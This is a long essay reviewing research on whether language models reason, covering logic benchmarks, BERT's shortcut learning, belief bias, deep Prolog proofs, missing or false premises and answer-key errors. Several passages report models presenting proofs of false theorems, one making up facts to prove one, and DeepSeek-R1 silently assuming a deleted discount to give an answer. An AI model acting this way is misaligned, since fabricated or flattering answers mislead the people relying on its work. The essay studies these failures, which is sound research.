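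There is a good case for testing a system on representative cases instead of checking that it applies rules exactly. Exact rule application guarantees very little about the answers, as the program that always outputs "4" shows, while such a test measures what users care about. It also reveals faults that examining the steps would miss, as the ratings of MYCIN's prescriptions did. And where a correct answer is easy to recognise, the process that produced it hardly matters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is more sceptical about AI reasoning, gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on, but they seem to work.

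Lawrence and Maasch agree that a zombie is good enough for some purposes, but they think test results are a poor guide when the cases change, when errors are rare, when somebody is trying to make the system fail, or when the stakes are high. They are right about rare errors. If a system answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on questions of the same kind is below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 mistakes. The limit no longer holds if the questions people ask differ from those in the test.

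Lawrence and Maasch also claim that any field that needs correct answers needs guarantees of validity, because a transition has to be valid before it can be sound. This follows only from their definition of soundness. A system can give correct answers without exact rules, and a hospital might reasonably prefer it if it errs less often than the available alternatives. But the hospital would have no reason to expect the same performance on unfamiliar patients. Mitchell similarly says that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

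Other researchers agree that the process matters but define reasoning differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines it as adaptive multi-step computation and proposes to evaluate it through the intermediate steps a model writes out. Lawrence and Maasch would not accept those steps as sufficient evidence. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that simulating reasoning counts as reasoning, and on this view a good enough zombie is a reasoner. The paper notes that models which imitate the written form of human reasoning succeed at tasks that once only people could do.

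### Harman and Minsky: is logic the right model?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected to treating the laws of logic as rules for thinking, and he developed this argument in his book *Change in View*. Harman (1984) says that modus ponens has no exceptions, but the corresponding rule of inference does. Suppose a clerk believes that all members may borrow and that Ann is a member, and then learns that the library has rightly refused to lend to Ann. The clerk's beliefs imply that Ann may borrow, which conflicts with what the clerk has learned. The sensible response is to give up one of those beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which one.

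Harman also worries about clutter. Anyone who can add believes, at least implicitly, that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and so on without end. Storing all of these beliefs explicitly would be wasteful, so a person who reasons well ignores almost everything that follows from what they believe.

Lawrence and Maasch can accommodate both points, since their rules may withdraw beliefs as well as add them, and a system may leave most consequences underived. This works only because their definition does not cover the choice of rule. A clerk with a rule for dropping the outdated record and a clerk with a rule for ignoring the news about Ann are equally process-valid. For Harman, a theory of reasoning should explain exactly this difference between the clerks. In *What reasoning might be*, Valaris (2017) goes further and argues that people's reasoning is not rule-following at all,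 because it has to reflect how the reasoner sees the evidence. Lawrence and Maasch avoid this challenge by making no claims about human minds.

In 1974 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued on more practical grounds that consistency and completeness were the wrong aims for an intelligent system. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, a decade of experience had by then shown that programs relying on general logical methods were "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that required a lot of knowledge. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky instead proposed "frames", which are bundles of expectations about familiar kinds of things.

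In a passage that Minsky included, his student Scott Fahlman shows how frames might handle exceptions. The "platypus" frame inherits everything from the "mammal" frame except live birth. A program that sees a three-legged cow adds points for matching features, subtracts some for the missing leg, and still accepts it as a cow. A logical program with the premises "all cows have four legs" and "this animal has three legs" would derive that it is not a cow. The derivation is valid, but the premise about cows is false, and people find it very hard to write premises without exceptions about everyday things.

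Minsky later wrote, in *Logical vs. Analogical*, that symbolic AI had become too rigid to use approximate knowledge because researchers were too concerned with consistency and provability. He thought these concerns would eventually be appropriate, but that the field was still too immature for them. His objection applies more to the logical programs of the 1970s than to Lawrence and Maasch, who require neither consistency nor completeness. Fahlman's points system would meet their definition if the program added up the points correctly, because a program can apply a rough rule exactly. When people say that hand-written rules have already failed and that AI needs only larger models, Lawrence and Maasch similarly reply that systems can learn their rules from data.

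### Exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, have the opposite goal to Minsky's. They propose "exact learning", which aims to be correct in every case, whereas machine learning normally aims for a low average error on cases like those in the training data. They argue that low average error is the wrong aim for general intelligence, especially in mathematics, science and engineering, where formal reasoning has to be flawless. To achieve exact learning, they suggest letting teacher and learner interact, and explaining an algorithm to the learner step by step instead of only showing it inputs and outputs.

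Long chains of reasoning are the best argument for defining reasoning as exact rule application. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of being entirely right. At one error per million lines, the chance of writing the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without an error would be about 1 in 24 million.

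Lawrence and Maasch cite György and colleagues in support, but their own requirement is weaker. If a system learned a rule that is right 95 per cent of the time and applied it exactly, it would be process-valid but would not have achieved exact learning, because the rule is sometimes wrong.

Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, is more hopeful about rules learned from ordinary experience. He gives the example of asking whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. People and recent language models can answer this without having seen any examples that pair Greek philosophers with kitchen appliances, presumably by chaining rules that they learned separately. In Valiant's system, Robust Logic, each rule updates an internal picture of a situation. He shows that chaining is sound if the rules hold for the range of situations the system deals with, even as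 the updates change the picture. This condition is hard to meet because a long chain may lead to situations unlike any the system learned its rules from.

Claude could produce the Riemann proof without being exact, because Lean's kernel rejected invalid steps and Claude could try again. This method works only where people have already written the premises and rules in a form a machine can check, but most questions people ask language models are in ordinary English.

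## Language models tested on premises supplied to them

A correct answer doesn't always show that a language model used the premises it was given. A model told that all birds have feathers and that sparrows are birds will almost certainly say that sparrows have feathers, but its training text probably described feathered sparrows many times. To test whether a model uses the premises, researchers write problems that nobody could answer from memory and have a separate program work out the correct answers.

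### Invented words and computed answers

In these tests, a generator program combines rules and facts at random, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the same problem in training. Many tests replace familiar words with invented ones so the model can't rely on knowledge of the world. The generator can make problems gradually harder by increasing the depth of the proof, which is the number of rules on its longest chain. A solver, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, then determines whether the conclusion follows.

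Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, borrow their nonsense words from Lewis Carroll. One of their problems, slightly reworded, has five premises:

- Everything is exactly one of three things, a tove, a borogove or a rath, and each kind has at least one member.
- Only toves will whiffle.
- Zindle or Bungo will whiffle.
- All raths chortled at Bungo.
- If Zindle will whiffle, then every rath is mimsy only if all borogoves chortled at Bungo.

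The model has to say which of six statements, if any, must be true.

| Statement | Must it be true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Zindle and Bungo will whiffle | no | Perhaps only Bungo will |
| 2. Every tove will whiffle | no | There may be another tove that won't |
| 3. Not all toves will whiffle | no | Bungo may be the only tove |
| 4. A tove will whiffle | yes | Zindle or Bungo will, and only toves do |
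| 5. No toves will whiffle | no | Statement 4 rules it out |
| 6. Zindle will whiffle | no | Perhaps only Bungo will |

The second and third premises are enough to derive statement 4, and the model has to notice that it can ignore the rest.

Rabern and colleagues use the solver Z3, which can test a conclusion by looking for an interpretation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Church's theorem shows that no procedure can determine whether such an interpretation exists for every first-order argument, so they use only formulas with at most two variables, for which such a procedure does exist.

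### Counting the rules instead of applying them

A high score on generated problems can still be misleading. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by today's standards. Each problem gave facts about a person called Alice, such as that she is happy, and rules, such as that she is kind if she is happy and tall. BERT had to say whether another adjective provably applied to her. Each problem used between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and the proofs were at most six steps deep.

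BERT can represent correct deduction on these problems. Zhang and colleagues showed this by setting its parameters by hand so that almost every layer applies the rules once. This version solved every problem up to depth 10. They then tested whether ordinary training on examples would teach BERT to solve them too.

Zhang and colleagues generated the examples in two ways. In the "rules first" method, a program picked facts and rules at random and then computed the answer. In the "answers first" method, it decided at random which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. Each method yielded 560,000 examples, some of which the researchers kept back for testing.

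| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules first | rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| rules first | answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| answers first | answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| answers first | rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT was almost perfectly accurate on new problems generated the same way as its training examples. On problems generated the other way, its accuracy fell at some depths to little more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After training on both kinds together, BERT scored 95.6 per cent at depth 6 on a mixture of the two, but only 55.2 per cent on a slightly altered version of "answers first".

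This happens because one can often guess the answer without applying any rules. Suppose the only adjectives are "happy", "tall" and "kind", Alice is happy, and the question is whether she is provably kind. If every rule has one condition, there are six possible rules, such as "if happy, then tall". Alice is provably kind if the problem includes "if happy, then kind", or both "if happy, then tall" and "if tall, then kind".

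| Number of rules | Possible problems | Problems in which Alice is provably kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| 2 | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| 3 | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| 4 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| 5 | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 (100%) |

If problems have one to four rules and each number of rules is equally common, a program that answers "yes" whenever there are at least three rules, without reading any of them, is right 82.5 per cent of the time. If the same problems are sampled so that half the answers at each number of rules are "no", the program is right 50 per cent of the time. Only the frequencies of the problems differ between the two cases.

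In the full-sized problems, too, the number of rules helped predict the answer. Among the "rules first" examples, the answer was "yes" in 49.9 per cent of the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7 per cent of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this clue for up to 80 rules by generating ten times as many problems and discarding most of them. BERT's accuracy at depth 6 on the "answers first" problems then rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent, which suggests that it had been using the clue. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer, and combinations of these features predict it better still. Balancing the answers for one combination of all three would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all such clues from training data is not feasible.

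BERT's failure shows that a network can have the capacity for correct deduction, score nearly 100 per cent on a test, and still not have learned to deduce. It doesn't show that current models use the same shortcuts, because they can write out intermediate steps, while BERT had to answer immediately and had learned only from questions paired with answers.

### Believable conclusions

When a problem uses familiar words, a model can also judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compares models with people on this. In one of its examples, all students read and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Another example has the same form, but replaces "write essays" with "are professors" and concludes that some students are professors. Both arguments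 are invalid, but people accept the first much more often. In a 1983 study, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

The models, which included GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, had the same bias as people, tending to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed. When the conclusion was unbelievable, most models' answers depended more on the logic. When the arguments used invented words, both people and models had only a slight bias towards answering "valid".

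Later studies found that this bias varies greatly between models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. Twelve did better when valid conclusions were plausible and invalid ones implausible. The difference was under 2 percentage points for the best models and as much as 46.9 points for weaker ones. Some of this difference may not be belief bias, because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions in invented words as unbelievable. A model that wrongly rejected valid arguments about "blargs" and "zimons" would therefore appear to show belief bias.

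*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses 1,280 arguments, written only with real words and balanced between true and false conclusions. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer directly, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with a false one. When it reasoned step by step first, these figures became 99 and 93 per cent. The paper also measures how much plausibility biases a model's verdicts, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (plausibility fully determines the verdict). Step-by-step reasoning reduced this bias from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in the newer Qwen3-14B.

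They also found a likely cause inside the networks. The pattern of internal activity that separates "valid" from "invalid" is similar to the one that separates "true" from "false", and adding the pattern for "true" could change a model's answer about an argument from "invalid" to "valid". Step-by-step reasoning may therefore limit the bias without removing its cause. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) warns that biases of this kind often return when the context changes.

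### LogicSkills: three skills tested separately

In February 2026, Rabern and colleagues released a test that separately examines three skills logic students learn: translating sentences into formulas, judging whether a conclusion follows, and showing that an argument is invalid by describing a countermodel. A countermodel is an interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

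Two people, 0 and 1, are enough for a countermodel to the library's invalid inference from "Dan may borrow" to "Dan is a member". Both may borrow, but only person 0 is a member, and "Dan" names person 1, so Dan may borrow without being a member. The language models had to build countermodels for harder arguments, using three objects.

Z3 checked the answers. For formalisation, which Rabern and colleagues call symbolisation, it accepted any formula logically equivalent to the correct one. For countermodels, it checked that the model made the premises true and the conclusion false. Each percentage below is based on 300 problems.

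| Model | Validity (English / invented words) | Formalisation (English / invented words) | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 / 46 | 14 / 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 / 84 | 69 / 66 | 12 |
| Phi-4 | 73 / 80 | 57 / 51 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 15 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76 / 81 | 81 / 80 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 85 / 87 | 72 / 74 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 / 96 | 79 / 76 | 13 |
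| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 / 96 | 76 / 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 97 / 95 | 85 / 82 | 89 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 99 / 99 | 94 / 97 | 99 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked the right conclusion but could rarely construct a countermodel. Across all the models, 73 per cent of the wrong countermodels were correctly formatted but failed, usually because they made a premise false. The validity problems were probably easier because each offered six conclusions, only one of them correct, so a model could pick the most promising one without being able to show why the other five don't follow.

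The last two models in the table are trained to write a long reasoning trace (the intermediate text before the answer), and they did well on all three skills. Invented words made little difference to any model. On average, the words lowered formalisation scores by 1.5 points and raised validity scores by 1.4, so these results give little sign that the models relied on knowledge about the world.

Rabern and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 100,000 formalisation problems and 100,000 countermodel problems. Its formalisation score rose from 8 to 96 per cent and its countermodel score from 0 to 23 per cent. Its score for judging validity fell, mostly because it often gave no answer. When it did answer, it was right about as often as before. A student who can formalise sentences and build countermodels has nearly everything needed to judge an argument, but this model didn't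 combine the two skills.

### Longer problems for the models of 2026

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tests models on 2,880 problems in ordinary English. The problems have chains of rules 5 to 20 steps long, with up to 20 extra rules added as distractions, and the correct answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 97.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.0 per cent. With its reasoning mode switched off, GPT-5.4 fell to 60.3 per cent. Distractions hardly affected Gemini, but 20 of them lowered Claude's accuracy from 86 to 77 per cent.

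A language model wrote the English versions of these problems from formulas. The same model then translated them back into formulas, and a solver confirmed that the answer was unchanged. This check catches many translation errors but would miss any that leave the answer the same.

Familiar words also caused a dispute that invented ones would have avoided. In one problem, DeepSeek V3.2 was given the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and had to decide whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. It answered yes, because Mersenne numbers are odd. Zheng and colleagues marked this wrong because the model was supposed to use only the premises, which don't include that fact. But the fact follows from the definition of a Mersenne number, so the case resembles "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married". If the model may add definitions and ordinary arithmetic,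 its answer is right, but then the premises contradict arithmetic and every other conclusion follows too.

In October, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) published much larger problems in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Each problem is a Prolog program with meaningless names such as p and q, and the model has to classify a given statement as provable or unprovable. Every program comes with one statement of each kind, so the number of rules gives no clue to the answer. Prolog solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

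All eight models scored almost perfectly on shallow proofs, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5, the best of them, remained accurate up to depth 16 but scored only 67 per cent at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 performed about as well as GPT-5.5 until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22.

As problems grew, many models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable, so its 91 correct answers on the unprovable ones are little evidence that it could distinguish the two. Even some of GPT-5.5's correct "unprovable" answers came with the wrong explanation.

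The Prolog proofs branch, so a proof of depth 20 uses far more rules than a chain of 20. The typical program at that depth has 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts, and the proof needs every rule. This would explain why GPT-5.5 struggled at depth 20 although its predecessor, GPT-5.4, easily handled chains of 20 rules. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also tested four of the models on programs of fixed length. Average accuracy fell from 86 per cent for proofs of depth 0 to 68 per cent at depth 10, so both length and depth make the problems harder.

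Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher token limit might help some models. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average, well below their limit of 64,000. Prolog's record of a successful proof at depth 22 typically has about 17,000 entries. The models could hardly have written out every step, which suggests that they stopped following the procedure long before they reached the limit.

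Belief bias has therefore become small in the strongest models, at least when they reason before answering. But accuracy on one set of problems still doesn't always carry over to different ones. Near-perfect scores on shallow Prolog problems did not predict the failures on deep ones, although the correct procedure is the same for both. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the BERT experiment on a commercial model, because its training data are secret.

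### What a faultless score allows one to say

The limit of 0.3 per cent for 1,000 faultless answers is one case of a general rule. Suppose a model answers n questions, drawn independently from the same source, without a mistake. If its true error rate on such questions is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher error rate, a faultless run would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 questions, the limit is 1 per cent. Three mistakes in 300, a score of 99 per cent, raise it to about 2.6 per cent. To show that a model errs less than once in a million questions, one would need about three million correct answers in a row.

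The questions also have to be independent. Poddar and colleagues used 160 arguments, made up of four versions each of 40 originals. A model that gets one version right is more likely to get the other three right, so a perfect score would be weaker evidence than a perfect score on 160 unrelated questions.

A correctly calculated upper limit on a model's error rate can mislead when the model is used on questions unlike those in the test. Suppose a model always fails on rules that contain "unless", and one test question in 10,000 has such a rule. A test of 1,000 questions has a 90 per cent chance of including none of these, so the model will probably get a perfect score, and the tester will report an error rate below 0.3 per cent. If the model makes no other errors, its true rate on questions like those in the test is 0.01 per cent, so the report is correct. But if an office uses the model to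 apply a statute, and half of its cases depend on a rule with "unless", at least half of the answers may be wrong, so the office needs a test drawn from its own cases.

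## Questions with a missing, false or contradictory premise

In a well-known arithmetic problem for schoolchildren, Kyle buys a book for $19.50 at a 25 per cent discount, and the student must find the original price. Kyle paid 75 per cent of that price, so it was 19.50 / 0.75 = $26. Small changes to the problem turn it into one that a careful reader should decline to answer.

| Change | New question | Correct response |
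|---|---|---|
| Delete the discount | What was the original price? | This does not follow: the discount could be anything |
| Assert a wrong result | Show that the original price was $24.38 | This is false: it was $26 |
| Add a conflicting premise | The original price was $30. How much did Kyle save? | This cannot be: 25 per cent off $30 is $22.50, not $19.50 |

In the last row, subtracting the prices gives a saving of $10.50, but 25 per cent of $30 is $7.50. Someone who does only one of these calculations won't notice the contradiction.

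If a problem gives a sale price of $19.50 but omits the discount, the best reply points out the omission and expresses the original price in terms of the discount. For a discount of d per cent, the original price was 19.50 / (1 − d/100), which is $32.50 at 40 per cent and $39 at 50 per cent. Replying "$26" is a mistake, even though that was the answer to the original problem, which stated the discount.

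### Models that were not told to look for a gap

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested language models on questions like the one without the discount. They define F(P, Q) as the set of answers to a question Q that follow from the premises P. The original question has exactly one such answer. If removing one premise from P changes the number of answers, the resulting question has a missing premise. The new number must be zero, because in classical logic removing a premise never adds a conclusion.

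They made the questions in four ways:

- They generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- They swapped the questions of simple word problems, which gave 300 mismatches. One describes how many cookies Paco ate and then asks how many pencils "she" has.
- They deleted one number from each of 582 school problems, including Kyle's, and people checked that nobody could still work out the answer.
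- They removed a necessary premise by hand from 58 competition problems.

Seven of the twelve models were reasoning models. GPT-4o judged from the last two paragraphs of each reply whether the model had answered or declined to. The table shows results for six of the models on the school problems, with length in tokens.

| Model | Length, original question | Length, premise missing | Declined to answer when a premise was missing |
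|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, while the others wrote about the same amount or less. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at recognising unanswerable questions. This is true of most of the reasoning models they tested, but o1 declined more often than any other model in the table. Even o1 answered over 40 per cent of the questions it should have declined. None of the six models declined more than 1.4 per cent of the original questions, so their refusals were not random.

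Most models declined far more often when the gap was obvious. Ten of the twelve declined at least 84 per cent of the mismatched questions, but none declined more than 39 per cent of the competition problems, where finding the gap takes some mathematics.

In 95.5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the school problems, at least one paragraph expressed doubt that the question could be answered, and on average this doubt first appeared in the second paragraph. Yet the model declined to answer only 16.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o judged the individual paragraphs as well, and its verdicts varied enough that Fan and colleagues repeated each one three times. The figures are therefore rough, but the gap between them is far too large for unstable judging to explain.

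For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote early in its reply about Kyle's book that nobody could calculate the original price without knowing the discount. It then suggested that 25 per cent might be standard, discussed sales tax and trick questions for many more paragraphs, and finally answered $26, "assuming a 25% discount". The researchers had deleted that same discount from the problem, so anyone grading the reply against the original answer would have marked it correct. The match may be a coincidence, since 25 per cent is a common discount, but the original problem may also have been in the model's training data. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023), for instance, had printed it in full.

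Fan and colleagues suspect that models write long replies to questions with a missing premise because of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The usual rewards favor a correct final answer in the right format and do too little to limit length. They also showed that the habit can spread from one model to another. After they trained a small ordinary model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unanswerable formulas, it wrote longer replies to school problems and declined to answer fewer of those with a missing premise.

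### A model asked whether the premises are enough

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) got a much better result in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*. OWL is a language for writing ontologies, which are sets of statements, called axioms, that define a field's terms. A university's ontology might state that every graduate is a student and that every student is enrolled in some course. Together, these axioms imply that every graduate is enrolled in some course, but this no longer follows if either axiom is deleted.

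Their test used Snomed CT, an ontology of medical terms with over 350,000 axioms. For each conclusion, the researchers found a smallest set of axioms from which it follows and mixed in an equal number of irrelevant ones. They made incomplete versions by removing one to four of the necessary axioms, and translated everything into English. OpenAI's o4-mini had to judge whether the remaining axioms were enough.

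The model's F1 score for recognising sufficient lists of axioms was about 0.93, however many axioms were missing. F1 combines the share of lists the model called sufficient that really were, and the share of sufficient lists that it recognised. Half of the lists were sufficient, so a program that always replied "sufficient" would have scored 0.67. But as more axioms went missing, the model's score for picking out the remaining relevant ones fell by up to 38 per cent.

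The two studies differ most obviously in their instructions. Yang and colleagues told the model to decide whether the axioms were sufficient and enter "yes" or "no" in a field. Fan and colleagues asked for a number, so the model had to question the request without being prompted to. But the studies also used different models and subject matter, and recognising a broken chain of definitions may be easier than recognising an underdetermined sum. Testing whether the instruction is what matters would require giving the same model the same problems with and without it.

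### Asking for proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) uses false premises instead of missing ones. It starts from over 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model used the official or best available solution to change each problem into a plausible but false statement, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then revised the statements and discarded the bad ones. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that certain polynomials have a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that all their roots are real.

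Ten models received the remaining 504 false statements as ordinary requests for a proof, with no hint that anything might be wrong. A reply failed if it presented a proof of the false statement. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning uncritical acceptance of a user's mistake. A reply passed if it pointed out the error or proved the original theorem instead, even without telling the user. GPT-5-mini graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 95 per cent of a sample of 250.

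| Model | "Proved" the false statement | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 46.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% |

o4-mini, which had so reliably recognised insufficient medical axioms, offered proofs of nearly half of these false theorems. Adding an instruction to check the statement before trying to prove it improved every model tested this way. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, by 34.1 percentage points, which cut its failures roughly in half. The models therefore failed partly because they had not been asked to check. Much of the improvement came from replies that solved the intended problem without mentioning the mistake, and a user who skims such a reply may go on believing the false statement.

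Models fail only partly because they can't do the mathematics. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7 per cent of the false statements when it couldn't prove the original statement, and still accepted 21.5 per cent when it could. Petrov and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of good replies, but its failure rate fell only from 55.6 to 51.0 per cent.

### Research mathematics and the models of 2026

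*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports newer models' results on a harder version of this test. The paper describes MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test consists of 87 false statements, made by altering results from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't provide a proof. The table shows each model's failures on this test and its marks for proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

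| Model | Claimed to prove the false statement | Mark in the olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.8% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, yet claimed to prove most of the false research statements. The difficulty of the material doesn't excuse this, because the model would have passed by saying it couldn't prove them. GPT-5.5 did much better than its predecessor, so this fault can evidently shrink quickly between models. These rates aren't comparable with those in BrokenMath, which used competition-level problems.

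The test assumes that the abstracts are correct. If a paper's result is wrong, its altered version may be true, and a model that proves the altered version will be penalized for a correct proof. A few such cases would hardly affect the table, but nobody can rule them out without checking the papers' proofs.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, also includes false theorems. One is a false implication about minimum spanning trees, the networks that connect a given set of points with the smallest total edge weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up facts to prove it. GPT-5 Pro recognised that it was false, but then tried to prove another false statement. On an algebra problem, the human grader reported that o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute the statement but still asserted that it was correct.

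### River crossings that nobody could complete

Test writers can also overlook an impossible question. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, which the researchers interpreted as a limit on the models' reasoning.

One of the puzzles was a river crossing. Several actors, each with an agent, had to cross in a boat that couldn't travel empty. No actor was allowed to be with another actor's agent unless their own agent was there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three pairs, and three in larger ones. A program checked the list of moves that each model wrote.

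Later that month, Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. A short argument confirms this:

1. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank contains only complete pairs.
2. At most three agents can leave in the first crossing that takes any. With six pairs, at least three complete pairs then remain on the starting bank.
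3. Somebody has to bring the boat back. Either all the agents who crossed return, which undoes the progress, or one complete pair returns, leaving at least four pairs on the starting bank.
4. The next crossing can't take all the remaining agents, because there are at least four of them and only three seats. The only other permitted crossing takes one complete pair, which leads back to the situation in step 2.

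So the agents can never all get across. With five pairs, only two need to remain in step 2 and three in step 3, so the last three agents can cross together and the puzzle is solvable.

The puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, so any model would score zero on them, even one that correctly replied that they could not be solved. Those results don't measure reasoning ability. But models also failed on solvable puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips, and the study's other puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, had solutions.

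*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., July 2025) repeated two of the original experiments. When the river crossings were all solvable, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks one at a time, models still ran into trouble at around eight disks, so the original claim held only for that puzzle.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a solution for 100 pairs is much easier to find than one for five pairs in a three-seat boat, although it is longer. The puzzle with 100 pairs is solvable only if the boat has at least four seats, and then a simple routine is enough: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across.

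### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to compare models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program compares each model's answer with a stored one. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

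| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

An error may be in a problem's wording or in its stored answer, so fewer than 42 per cent of the stored answers may have been wrong. Even so, 42 per cent is a remarkable error rate for a test that experts had vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so few people can check one properly. A wrong stored answer is also hard to notice from the results, because a problem that every model fails looks especially difficult, as the test's problems were meant to be.

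Other fields have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports in its full title that expert regrading revealed "broken evaluations" and that models had scored close to the maximum on leading physics tests.

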